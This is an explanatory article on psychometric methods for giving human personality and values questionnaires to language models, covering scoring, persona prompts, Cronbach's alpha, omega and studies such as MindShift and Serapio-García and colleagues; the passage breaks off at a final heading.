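# Reliability and validity in personality and values questionnaires given to language models

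## How human questionnaires are given to language models

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, and respondents rate how well each one describes them. Each group of items is meant to measure a trait or value, called a construct. For example, "is outgoing, sociable" is an item for the construct extraversion. Decades of research on people have linked their scores to other facts about them, such as how acquaintances describe them.

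Since at least 2022, researchers have given questionnaires written for people to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Models usually return a rating, so scores are easy to collect, and published papers have used them to describe models as agreeable, conscientious or psychopathic. Many of these papers defend the scores with statistics that measure how consistent the answers are. Researchers disagree about how much consistent answers can show about a language model.

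### From prompt to score

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) prints the complete prompt for one item. The prompt instructs the model to indicate how far it agrees with a statement, gives the statement ("I am someone who is outgoing, sociable"), lists five numbered answers from 1 for "Disagree" to 5 for "Agree", and ends with "Answer:". A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's text, tells the model to reply with a single letter or number. The software limits the reply to one token, which the researchers record if it is one of the five numbers.

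Suppose the model returns 4. This item is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement counts towards the construct, so the 4 enters the extraversion score unchanged. Another extraversion item reads "tends to be quiet", and the item list of the *BFI-2-XS*, a 15-item short form of the same inventory, marks it as reverse-keyed: agreement counts against extraversion. Before combining the answers, the researcher flips this one:

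recoded answer = 6 − answer

On a scale from 1 to 5, the answer to a reverse-keyed item is subtracted from 6 before scoring, so a 5 becomes 1, a 4 becomes 2, and a 3 stays the same. (The constant is the lowest code plus the highest, so a scale from 1 to 6 needs a 7.) If a model answers 4 to an item describing it as outgoing and 4 to the reverse-keyed item "tends to be quiet", the second answer is recoded as 2 and the mean of the two items is 3, the midpoint. That score suggests a moderately outgoing respondent, although the model agreed with both descriptions. Similarly, on a full scale where half the items are reverse-keyed, a score of 3 can come from neutral answers throughout or from agreement with every item.

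### The instruments

Most studies use inventories of the Big Five, a description of personality by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short phrases. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) revised it into a 60-item version that divides the five traits into 15 narrower facets. The old openness scale had eight forward-keyed items, where agreement raises the score, and two reverse-keyed items, where agreement lowers it, so a person who tended to agree with any statement scored as open-minded. Every BFI-2 scale has equal numbers of both, so this tendency cancels out. The full IPIP-NEO measures the same five traits with 300 items from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection. The 50-item Big Five Markers come from the same pool.

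The HEXACO-60 measures six traits with ten items each, including honesty-humility, which is not one of the Big Five. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave it to people and to three versions of GPT. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, measures what a person considers important, such as security, achievement or tradition. Each item describes someone who cares about a certain thing, and the respondent rates how much that person is like them, usually on a six-point scale. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items.

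### Choices in administration

A person who completes a questionnaire in one sitting remembers their earlier answers, but a model has access to its earlier answers only if the researcher includes them in its context window. *MindShift* (2025), a study of how models respond to personality descriptions, gave the model each statement separately so that no answer could influence another. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, also sent one item per request and received one integer in return. Peereboom and colleagues put the questionnaires in the prompt with pseudo-code that kept the answers in a fixed format. Sühr and colleagues tried both a new context for every item and a running context containing all previous items and answers.

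Asking all the questions in one running conversation is closer to how people take the test, but it makes consistent answers harder to interpret. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, points out that the model generates each answer from text that includes its earlier answers. If a chance feature of the wording influences the first answer, later ones may agree with it simply because coherent text continues that way. Sixty coherent answers to sixty separate requests are better evidence of consistency, since the model could not see its other answers.

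Researchers also choose between generated text and token probabilities. With a model whose weights are public, they can read off the probability of each possible next token without generating anything. Sühr and colleagues did this for Llama 2, Meta's openly released model. They kept the probabilities of the answer codes and divided each by their sum:

p(k) = q(k) / [q(1) + q(2) + q(3) + q(4) + q(5)]

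Here q(k) is the model's raw probability for code k. Suppose the raw values are 0.10 for code 3, 0.30 for code 4 and 0.20 for code 5, with the other 0.40 spread over tokens that don't answer the question, such as the opening of a refusal. Dividing each value by their sum, 0.60, gives the three codes probabilities of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. The most probable answer is 4, and the probability-weighted mean is 4.17. This method keeps information that a single generated token loses, but it discards the 0.40, so it assigns a definite answer to a model that would often have declined to give one.

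Some researchers do not use a rating scale. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) includes a ten-item Big Five form on which the model must reply with one of five phrases, and any other wording is invalid. For another instrument, the researchers present a scenario and compute the probability the model assigns to each of five prewritten replies. Those replies never appear in the prompt, so the model does not pick from a visible list.

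Refusals and unusable replies are common enough to matter. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English and logged every item that still lacked a valid answer after retries. Overall, 13 per cent of answers were missing, ranging from 2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. More than a third were missing on one extraversion scale, while the models nearly always answered items about dominance or sadistic impulses. Shao and colleagues analysed the gaps as data. Plisiecki and colleagues treated such gaps as missing values, and Sühr and colleagues filled them with a 3. Because a 3 stays a 3 when reverse-worded items are recoded, a model that declines to rate itself as either outgoing or quiet is scored as having given two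 perfectly consistent answers.

Researchers also choose whom the model should answer as. Plisiecki and colleagues used three framings. One left the respondent's identity open, one told the model to answer as a prototypical human and expressly not as an AI, and one told it to answer as itself, using whatever functional counterparts of human experience it might have. A persona prompt describes a particular person. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), the description came from a real participant's ratings on 20 Big Five items, and the model filled in other questionnaires as that participant. The aim was to predict the participant's own answers rather than to measure the model's own traits.

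### What counts as the respondent

Reliability statistics and factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, both require differences between respondents. A single completed questionnaire has none, so researchers have drawn them from three sources.

Researchers can treat each model as one respondent among many, as Plisiecki and colleagues did with 50 models and 45 questionnaires. This design measures differences between products, so it suits product comparisons, but some of the respondents are related. Shao and colleagues found nearly overlapping profiles for two Claude models, which makes them hard to count as two independent respondents.

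Researchers can treat repeated samples from one model as separate respondents. Peereboom and colleagues collected 401 responses from each GPT version to match their human sample, and varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. These respondents differ only because of random sampling and slightly different temperature settings, so their answers may vary very little. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis.

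Researchers can also give one model many personas. Sühr and colleagues used 100 short self-descriptions, including one of a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. They did this because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no variation on most items without personas, even at higher temperatures. Most of the differences between these respondents therefore came from differences between the descriptions that the researchers put into the prompt.

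The same reliability coefficient can describe variation among different models, among repeated outputs from one model, or among written personas. There is no settled statistical practice for choosing among the three. Peereboom and colleagues note that an instrument cannot be validated on a single individual, so they assumed that a model resembles a population. Lin holds that a model is neither, and warns that analysing 1,000 outputs as if 1,000 people had answered makes the margins of error far too narrow.

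### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which scores are consistent, whatever they measure. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures and supports the way they use it. Lin illustrates both with thermometers. A thermometer is unreliable if its readings for one healthy person jump from normal to a high fever and then to well below normal, and nobody could use it to diagnose a fever. A clinical thermometer in boiling water is reliable, but its reading is not a valid measure of the water's temperature, because it shows its maximum of about 107°F every time and so provides almost no information about the water.

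A test can be consistent in several ways. Test-retest reliability is agreement between one occasion and the next, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different wordings of the same test. Internal consistency is agreement among the items of one scale. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which they compute from the variances of the items and of the total score. Poor reliability limits how strongly a test can correlate with other measures, because random error weakens every correlation. In the standard theory, a score with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate with a perfectly measured outcome at no more than √0.40, or about 0.63. Higher reliability raises this limit, but the actual correlation may still be low.

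Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that shows in their test performance. A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of lawlike relations that tie it to other constructs and, at some points, to observable things. Their invented example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Reporting this correlation alone needs no defence, but proposing that the test measures proneness to anxiety leads to predictions that can be checked. Scores should correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale. They should be unrelated to social class or career plans, which would make the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition less plausible. If the predictions hold up, a researcher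 may keep the interpretation but can never prove it.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, replaced the nomological network with two conditions for validity, that the attribute exists and that variation in it causes variation in the test results. On this view, correlations with other measures are irrelevant to whether a test is valid, and validating it means finding out how the attribute produces the answers.

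The two accounts lead to different conclusions about language models. If a model has learned from its training text how anxious people answer many kinds of questionnaires, then under suitable personas its anxiety scores will correlate with its scores for tension and low mood much as human scores do. For Cronbach and Meehl, these correlations would be some support for validity. The strength of that support would depend on how far the network of relationships extends beyond questionnaires to other things the model does. For Borsboom and colleagues, the correlations would be no support until someone identified a state in the model that plays the role of anxiety and causes the answers. Peereboom and colleagues adopt the causal account. Lin also gives it weight, noting that human anxiety presupposes a persisting self and a body that threats can harm, neither of which anyone has established for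 current models.

Under a strict reading of the causal account of validity, a customer survey is invalid if the firm has not settled whether satisfaction exists as a quantity inside each customer, even if the survey helps the firm improve its service. For modest practical uses like this, a good record of predictions may be enough. But saying that a model has a trait is a claim about what exists in the model, so the causal conditions are hard to avoid.

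### The argument from consistent answers

A researcher who goes from a completed questionnaire to the personality of a model relies, often without spelling it out, on four premises:

1. The model's answers are consistent.
2. Consistent answers reflect one construct.
3. That construct is the human trait for which psychologists wrote the questionnaire.
4. The trait shows in the model's behaviour.

Reliability statistics are relevant to the first premise but do not establish the second, because answers can move together for reasons other than a shared construct, such as a habit of agreeing or a persona prompt that determines many answers at once. Cronbach and Meehl advised test publishers against listing such statistics under "validity", and added that high internal consistency can even lower validity. The third premise requires that the questionnaire relate to the trait in models as it does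 in people, which is called measurement invariance. Testing the fourth requires comparing the model's answers about itself (self-report) with its behavior in tasks. The fourth could hold even if the third fails, because a score might predict what a model does while measuring something with no human counterpart.

Researchers who give these inventories to people rarely have to argue for their reliability and validity again, because the inventories have a long record of testing on people. Soto and John, for example, checked the BFI-2 against descriptions by the respondents' peers. For language models, Sühr and colleagues say that nobody may infer a personality trait from consistent answers without a new examination.

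How many of these premises a study needs depends on what it claims. Lin's dual-validity framework combines the psychometric question of what a score means with the experimental question of whether a study's design supports its causal conclusions. A study that questions simulated Chinese respondents in Chinese and simulated Americans in English has a flawed design even if its scores are sound, because it cannot separate the effects of culture and language. The least demanding use of a model in the framework is as a tool, for example to code interview transcripts. The next three levels involve claims about the model itself. Behavioural characterisation describes the patterns a model shows under stated conditions. Human simulation also claims that these patterns match data from a particular human population, and cognitive modelling adds the claim that the model's inner processes shed light on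 human thought. Each level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it.

The ladder is useful, but its middle rungs are not clearly ordered. The claim that a model reproduces human answer patterns does not imply that it has a disposition of its own, or vice versa. A model could forecast the answers of thousands of survey respondents but have no stable tendencies when nobody assigns it a character. Researchers can test such a forecast by comparing it with the real respondents' answers, and this test hardly depends on the fourth premise. Shao and colleagues make a narrower claim than either of these. They report reproducible, model-specific response profiles and decline to call them human-like traits, which commits them to little beyond the first premise. Claiming that a model is extraverted in the same sense as a person requires all four premises.

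## Internal consistency and what Cronbach's alpha can show

Researchers who claim that a model's answers are consistent usually support the claim with one number per scale, Cronbach's alpha. This practice comes from psychology, where most researchers report only alpha. McNeish (2017), in *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here*, searched three leading psychology journals for articles from 2014 to 2016 that reported a scale's reliability. Of the 118 articles he found, 109 reported only alpha.

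### The formula

For a scale of k items, with the reverse-keyed items already recoded,

alpha = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total score)]

An item's variance measures how much respondents differ in their answers to it, and the covariance of two items measures how far their answers rise and fall together. The variance of the total score is the sum of the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances of all pairs. When the items are unrelated, the covariances are zero and so is alpha. When respondents who rate themselves high on one item also rate themselves high on the others, the total varies more and alpha moves towards 1. For example, if three items each have a variance of 1 and each pair has a covariance of 0.5, the variance of the total is 3 + 2 × (3 × 0.5) = 6, and alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75.

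If the items all have the same variance, alpha depends only on their number and on r, their mean correlation:

standardized alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Researchers can always calculate standardized alpha by first rescaling the items to have equal variance. Cortina (1993) points out that it is appropriate only if they also add up the rescaled items to make the score. When they add up raw ratings, items that vary more count for more in the total, and raw alpha takes this into account.

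Cronbach's alpha is undefined when every respondent gives the same answers, because the total score then has zero variance. It therefore can't be calculated from repeated runs of a model that answers identically each time, even though the answers are perfectly consistent across runs. Alpha can also change when a different group of respondents takes the same questionnaire.

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 13 scales under two kinds of persona. One kind came from a dataset of four- or five-sentence self-descriptions, and the other listed the age, job, education and similar details of real survey participants. With the self-descriptions, all but two scales for GPT-3.5 and every scale for GPT-4 reached an alpha of 0.70, a customary minimum. With the demographic personas, GPT-3.5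 reached 0.70 on three scales and GPT-4 on four, and several values lay between 0.10 and 0.50.

Alpha cannot exceed 1, but it falls below zero when the items covary negatively on average. Two items that correlate at −0.20, for example, have a standardized alpha of −0.50. Sijtsma (2009) mentions the usual cause, forgetting to recode the reverse-keyed items, in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*. With a language model, alpha can also be negative after correct recoding if the model tends to agree with both a statement and its opposite.

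### Three scales with nearly the same alpha

Suppose a scale has ten items with a mean correlation of 0.30:

10 × 0.30 / (1 + 9 × 0.30) = 3.00 / 3.70 = 0.81

Most psychologists would accept this scale, and the items do have something in common. Now suppose a scale has 60 items with a mean correlation of 0.05:

60 × 0.05 / (1 + 59 × 0.05) = 3.00 / 3.95 = 0.76

Here a respondent's answer to one item barely helps predict their answer to another. Alpha is still fairly high because the scale is long. Its 60 items form 1,770 pairs, and the tiny covariances within those pairs add up.

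The last scale has ten items in two unrelated sets of five, say five about sociability and five about tidiness. Items correlate at 0.60 within each set and at zero across sets. Of the 45 pairs, 20 lie within a set, so the mean correlation is 20 × 0.60 / 45 = 0.267:

10 × 0.267 / (1 + 9 × 0.267) = 2.67 / 3.40 = 0.78

The total combines two traits, so a sociable, untidy respondent and a quiet, tidy one can get the same score. A reader could not tell this from the alpha of 0.78.

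Alpha can be high when items measure several underlying dimensions and low when they measure only one. Sijtsma illustrates this with sets of six items that all have an alpha of 0.533. In one set the items form three unrelated pairs, in another they form two unrelated groups of three, and in another they all depend on a single dimension. He also shows that, with a single dimension throughout, lowering the correlation between items from 0.60 to 0.04 reduces alpha from 0.90 to 0.20.

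He therefore objects that researchers read a high alpha as proof that the items measure the same thing, and then take the trait's validity for granted without investigating it. In a later paper, *Delimiting coefficient alpha from internal consistency and unidimensionality* (2015), he argues that whether items belong together is a question of validity, since it concerns what the test measures. Items for some attributes need not belong together. A checklist of stressful events could be a good record of how much stress someone has been through, even if losing a job and losing a parent rarely coincide.

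### What alpha assumes and what omega relaxes

In classical test theory, a respondent's true score is the average they would get over endless independent repetitions of the test. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, and the remainder is random error. Nobody can give a person the same test over and over with no memory of it, so psychologists estimate reliability from a single sitting. Alpha is one such estimate. It equals reliability under these conditions:

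- A single factor underlies all the items.
- Every item has the same loading, which means that it depends on the factor equally strongly. (The technical name is essential tau-equivalence.)
- The errors of different items are uncorrelated.

McNeish adds that the usual calculation also assumes continuous, normally distributed answers, which a five-point scale does not supply.

Items seldom have equal loadings, and when the loadings differ, alpha underestimates reliability. McNeish cites a simulation in which a true reliability of 0.70 could produce an alpha in the mid-0.50s. Correlated errors can instead make alpha too high. If two items share an odd phrase that makes some respondents answer both too high, the shared error adds to the items' covariance, which the formula treats as consistency.

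McDonald's omega drops the requirement of equal loadings. The researcher fits a one-factor model to the answers, which gives each item a loading and an error variance, and then computes

omega = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances]

Suppose five standardized items have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The loadings sum to 3.0 and the error variances to 2.94, so omega is 9 / 11.94 = 0.75. Alpha for the same items is 0.73. The gap is often this small. Petrov and colleagues computed alpha, omega and a third coefficient for all their scales and found few differences.

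*A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP* notes that omega can approximate reliability only if the one-factor model is acceptable for the data. That model does not suit the scale about sociability and tidiness. If everything that the items in a set do not share is error, the reliability of the ten-item total is 0.88, but alpha is only 0.78. Omega is lower still, at 0.68, because a one-factor model fitted to these correlations has loadings of 0.77 for the five items in one set and zero for the other five. Even the correct value of 0.88 would only mean that a mixture of two traits is repeatable.

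Defenders of alpha accept most of this but say the problem is how people use it. In *Part II* (2021), Sijtsma and Pfadt argue that if errors are uncorrelated, alpha is a lower bound on reliability, and is close to the true value when one factor approximately accounts for the items. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* reports that in such cases alpha is usually too low by no more than a few hundredths. Sijtsma and Pfadt therefore recommend using factor analysis to find out which items belong together, then computing alpha for each group. Revelle and Zinbarg, in *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the glb*, prefer a version of omega, but they agree that alpha is not the right statistic for how well a test measures one concept.

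A researcher can estimate a model's true score by giving it the same questionnaire a thousand times, each time in a fresh context. The model gives nearly the same answers each time if the randomness of its output is turned off. The scores' reliability in the classical sense is then close to 1 whatever the alpha, provided that the personas or models being compared differ at all. Cronbach's own reading of alpha makes more sense for such data. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* quotes him as saying that alpha estimates the correlation to expect between two tests drawn at random from a pool of similar items. A high value then suggests that respondents would be ranked similarly if the researcher had picked other items of the same kind.

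Factor analysis also has to cover more than one scale at a time. In Petrov and colleagues' data, the generic personas had acceptable alphas, yet the Big Five traits correlated with one another much more strongly than they do in people. This problem can't be detected from the alphas because each is calculated only from the items of its own scale.

### Good statistics from items without content

Even when one factor fits and alpha is high, the factor may have nothing to do with the construct in the scale's title. In 2017 Andrew Maul published three experiments in which people answered questionnaires with little or no meaning. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias and colleagues, 2020) summarises his design and figures. In one experiment, Maul took a published scale on whether intelligence can change, replaced "intelligence" with the invented word "gavagai", and gave it to 400 people.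 One item read "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". Alpha was 0.91, two correlated factors accounted for nearly all the shared variance, and the scores correlated 0.41 with scores on the original scale. In the other two experiments, the items were scrambled Latin filler text or had no text, just a number. Alpha was 0.96 in both, and a single factor accounted for 92 and 98 per cent of the shared variance, respectively.

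Maul concluded that researchers should expect favourable statistics from survey data by default and should not count them as evidence of validity. Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, thought this went too far, because researchers who write real questionnaires often have to drop and reword items before the statistics look good. Maul's items were exceptional because they were interchangeable, and people answer interchangeable items alike however they understand them. Someone who takes "gavagai" to mean shyness, and believes shyness can change, will answer all eight items accordingly. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have found the results much more damaging if they had come from items picked at random from different scales.

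Arias and colleagues tested this by repeating the gavagai experiment with 610 people and asking them what they had thought the word meant. Four in five had given it a meaning, and the consistency came mostly from them. Alpha was 0.92 overall and 0.97 among those who had read the word as "intelligence" or "personality", but only 0.55 among the 114 people who had given it no meaning.

That explanation works less well for Latin filler, so they also asked 548 people how well seven made-up adjectives, such as "cethonit", described them. Alpha was 0.89, and a one-factor model fitted the answers better than it fitted answers to seven real adjectives for extraversion. Closer analysis showed that people fell into three groups: those who chose the midpoint, those who rejected everything and those who answered more or less at random. This mixture of answering habits had produced the correlations that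 a trait would produce, although there was no trait running from low to high. The same people's answers to seven real statements on unrelated subjects showed no common factor, as Rhemtulla and colleagues would have predicted.

Maul's default expectation is therefore too strong for items with varied content. But the experiments show that a high alpha and a single factor are compatible with a shared trait, with interpretations that differ from person to person, and with habits of using the rating scale. Rhemtulla and colleagues recommend distinguishing these explanations by studying how respondents arrive at their answers and comparing the answers with behaviour. Researchers who test language models also need to distinguish them, and have less reason to assume that their respondents produce answers the way people do.

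### MindShift and the MMPI

*MindShift* uses these statistics to support a claim of validity. The study adapts the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements, and uses 15 scales for problems such as anxiety, depression and cynicism. Each model answered as 100 personas, first with a short everyday description and then with a psychological description added. Each scale had three such additions, which were meant to lower the score, raise it mildly or raise it strongly. The paper concludes from its tests that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models.

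Cronbach's alpha was around 0.8 for most models, similar to published values for people. Alpha measures only internal consistency, and a long scale can reach 0.80 even when its items are weakly correlated. With 30 items, about the length of the longer MMPI scales, a mean inter-item correlation of 0.12 is enough. The respondents were also personas, and if the calculation included answers given under the added psychological descriptions, a passage about despair would have raised scores on many depression items together, inflating alpha.

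The inventory also has validity scales, which check whether a set of answers is fit to interpret. TRIN uses pairs of statements with opposite content to detect respondents who answer "true" to both or "false" to both. It flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96 per cent of the time, and the researchers excluded that model. VRIN counts pairs of answers that contradict each other in either direction. Models with VRIN scores above 80, the conventional cutoff for people, gave untrustworthy results, and alpha began to decline at scores above 60.

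These checks are a strength, and most questionnaires given to language models have nothing like them. However, "validity" has a narrower sense here than in the paper's conclusion. The checks identify uninterpretable profiles, but a respondent can pass them and still have a score that measures something other than the trait. The link between VRIN and alpha adds little, because the two statistics partly measure the same inconsistency. A respondent who contradicts itself on similar items also lowers the correlations from which alpha is computed.

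The score shifts bear more directly on validity. In large instruction-tuned models from the Qwen-2 and Llama 3 families, strong descriptions moved scores in the expected direction in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, and descriptions meant to lower scores did so in 95 to 97 per cent. Accuracy was about two points lower in smaller models and about four points lower in models without instruction tuning. Alpha cannot provide this kind of evidence, which comes from changing the descriptions and measuring how the scores respond. If a scale measured only a habit of answering "true", its scores would not have moved in the expected direction so often.

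The researchers changed the text of the prompt. The strong description for depression has the persona report severe depression, with constant brooding, tears, pessimism and suicidal thoughts. A model that then marks statements about low mood as true has applied the description to statements with similar content. This is good evidence that the scale can detect the role a model has been told to play. It would be evidence about a trait of the model itself only if the prompt had altered such a trait, and the study does not test for one. The study's introduction states that language models lack intrinsic psychological traits, which fits the role-playing interpretation much better than it fits the study's conclusion.

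The design also doesn't show how specific the shifts are. The accuracy measure uses only the scale that matches each description, so it would have been the same if the depression text had raised anger and health complaints just as much. That result would make a clinician doubt that the scales measure different things. Some descriptions also match their scales poorly. The one meant to lower anxiety portrays a careless, self-centred and cynical person with little empathy, and never mentions being calm. To check the descriptions, the researchers had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rank them by how well they fitted. Its rankings were stable, but it may well share the associations of the models under test.

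*MindShift* also reports that models from the same family had similar profiles, and presents this as evidence of validity. The similarity shows that the profiles are not arbitrary, but any stable difference in how model families answer true-or-false questions would produce the same clusters, even if it had nothing to do with anxiety or cynicism.

Only the comparisons with other tasks use data from outside the questionnaire. Models that scored higher on the Defensiveness scale, which in people indicates reluctance to admit problems, wrote longer answers to two sets of reasoning questions (rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.81). On one set of questions, models that scored higher on depression changed their answers more often when the researchers made the request more polite or more rude (correlation of 0.78). On the other set, the answers stayed consistent. Among Mistral models, those that scored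 higher on Defensiveness did worse on a public leaderboard (correlation of −0.86).

In a nomological network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described, the theory has to predict links like these. The theory of defensiveness doesn't imply that a defensive respondent will explain its reasoning at greater length. Instruction tuning is a simpler explanation, since it can make models both wordier and less willing to endorse symptoms. The tuned version of Gemma-2 9B, for example, scored 54 on defensiveness and the untuned version scored 39, although the tuned version of Falcon-7B scored lower than the untuned one. The samples were also small, judging by the p-values reported for the correlations with answer length and answer changes, which correspond to about eleven models. With 18 scales, two measures of behaviour and two sets of questions, there were up to 72 correlations, so a strong one could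 have appeared by chance. If the depression scale predicted unstable answers in a new group of models, on questions chosen beforehand, that would support using it as a warning sign, even if what it measures in a model has little in common with depression.

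## Consistency produced by prompts and personas

Alpha is high only when many of a scale's items move up or down together from one simulated respondent to the next. Repeated runs of one model with the same prompt barely differ. Raising the temperature adds variation, but if researchers send each item in a separate request, the randomness in one answer is unrelated to the randomness in the next. Alpha is then about zero, however stable the model's average answers are. In most studies, the variation that items share comes from text that the researchers add to the prompt.

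### The study behind the method

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues developed a systematic way to do this in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They later extended the preprint to 18 models, and a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The models, which include PaLM, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, are now well out of date, and the study matters mainly as the origin of the method. Petrov and colleagues, for example, based their prompts on it.

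Each prompt told the model to respond in a way that matched a short biography, introduced a statement, gave the statement, and ended with the answer scale. The researchers varied three parts:

- 50 biographies of a few sentences each, from a public dataset of dialogues
- 5 introductions, such as "Considering the statement" and "Thinking about the statement"
- 5 wordings of the sentence that explains the answer scale

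This gives 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 combinations, and the researchers treated each one as a simulated respondent. Each respondent answered 419 items, one per prompt, from the full IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 scales for related matters such as aggression, creativity and values. The researchers always took the model's most probable permitted answer, so differences between respondents came from the prompts and not from random sampling.

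They calculated alpha for each of the five IPIP-NEO traits and correlated the IPIP-NEO scores with the BFI scores across the 1,250 respondents. Two scales for the same trait should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and scales for different traits should correlate much less (discriminant validity).

| Model | Tuned to follow instructions | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Mean correlation, same trait | Mean correlation, different traits (ignoring sign) |
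|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | no | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | yes | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | yes | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | no | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | yes | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Instruction tuning made the largest difference. Two tuned versions of PaLM with 62 billion parameters had average reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s across alpha, omega and a third coefficient. The untuned model of the same size had an alpha below 0.70 on every trait. Among tuned models, larger ones generally did better, and the small Mistral 7B Instruct had alphas of only 0.29 to 0.53.

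### Item, prompt and noise

It helps to split each answer into three parts:

answer = average answer to the item + prompt effect + noise

The average is taken over all the prompts. The prompt effect is the amount by which one prompt moves all of a scale's items together. Noise is whatever remains, such as random sampling or a reaction of one particular item to one particular prompt. Suppose the prompt effects have variance P, and the noise has variance N for every item and is unrelated from item to item. Each item then has variance P + N, each pair of items has covariance P, and for k items

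alpha = kP / (kP + N)

Alpha measures how consistently the items reflect differences among the prompts, and its formula does not include the average answer. If a model rated itself one point higher on every extraversion item under every prompt, alpha would be the same, even though that constant tendency is the closest thing in these data to the model's own extraversion.

Flan-PaLMChilla, one of the study's two tuned 62-billion-parameter models, gave the same answer to two items under all 1,250 prompts. Because these answers had no variance, the researchers had to drop both items, so alpha was calculated without the model's steadiest answers.

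A made-up example shows how a biography raises alpha. A researcher gives a model a scale of three forward-keyed extraversion items under four wordings of the instruction, first without a biography and then with each of two biographies. Each cell gives the model's answers to the three items.

| Instruction | No biography | Sociable biography | Shy biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 |
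| Wording 2 | 4, 2, 2 | 5, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Wording 3 | 2, 4, 2 | 3, 5, 3 | 1, 3, 1 |
| Wording 4 | 2, 2, 4 | 3, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 3 |

Without a biography, each item has a variance of 1 and the items are uncorrelated. The total score has a variance of 3, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/3) = 0. The sociable biography adds one point to every answer and the shy one subtracts a point. Across those eight prompts, each item has a variance of 2, the total has a variance of 12, and alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 6/12) = 0.75. Alpha rises because the researcher added a sentence or two that push all three items the same way, even though the model reacts to the wordings just as erratically as before.

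On a long scale, a prompt can produce high consistency even if its effect on each answer is quite weak. Each IPIP-NEO trait has 60 items, and with that many, alpha reaches 0.95 when the prompt effect accounts for 24 per cent of the variance in a single answer.

Some of the biographies that Serapio-García and colleagues call generic describe personality directly, though most are about food, jobs, pets and hobbies. One person is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family, and another parties hard in the Atlanta club scene. Others are so organised that people notice, or have depression and anxiety and rarely go out. A model that can follow such a description will answer dozens of items to match it.

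The biographies probably account for most of the variation. Petrov and colleagues kept the instruction and answer scale fixed because the earlier study had found that changing them made little difference. If most of the variation does come from the biographies, the 1,250 respondents are closer to 50 people with 25 near-copies each. Even 50 is slightly too many, since two biographies describe the same pizza lover named Tom and two describe the same widowed photographer. Copies don't bias alpha or the correlations upwards, but they make the estimates look more precise than they are. The study's significance tests use a sample size of 1,250.

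This also explains why Petrov and colleagues got much lower alphas when they replaced the self-descriptions with demographic details. They suggest that the self-descriptions contained more information about how a person thinks, feels and behaves. In the formula, replacing them with age, job and education makes P smaller. A real 45-year-old accountant's level of extraversion affects all of their answers, but a model given each item separately, with only the age and job, has no definite level to draw on. It could interpret every item correctly and still produce a low alpha.

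The wording of the answer scale can have a similar effect to a biography. Suppose the extra point in the table came from a wording that makes the model choose higher numbers regardless of the statement. With three forward-keyed items, alpha would again be 0.75. If one of the three were reverse-keyed, recoding would reverse its shift, the total's variance would fall to 4, and alpha would be 3/2 × (1 − 6/4) = −0.75.

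The untuned PaLM model's conscientiousness answers had an alpha of −0.55 but an omega above 0.99. The model may have shifted all its raw answers together. Some software for omega automatically flips items that load negatively on the common factor, so such answers would look almost perfectly consistent by omega and badly inconsistent by alpha.

### The same personas in every test

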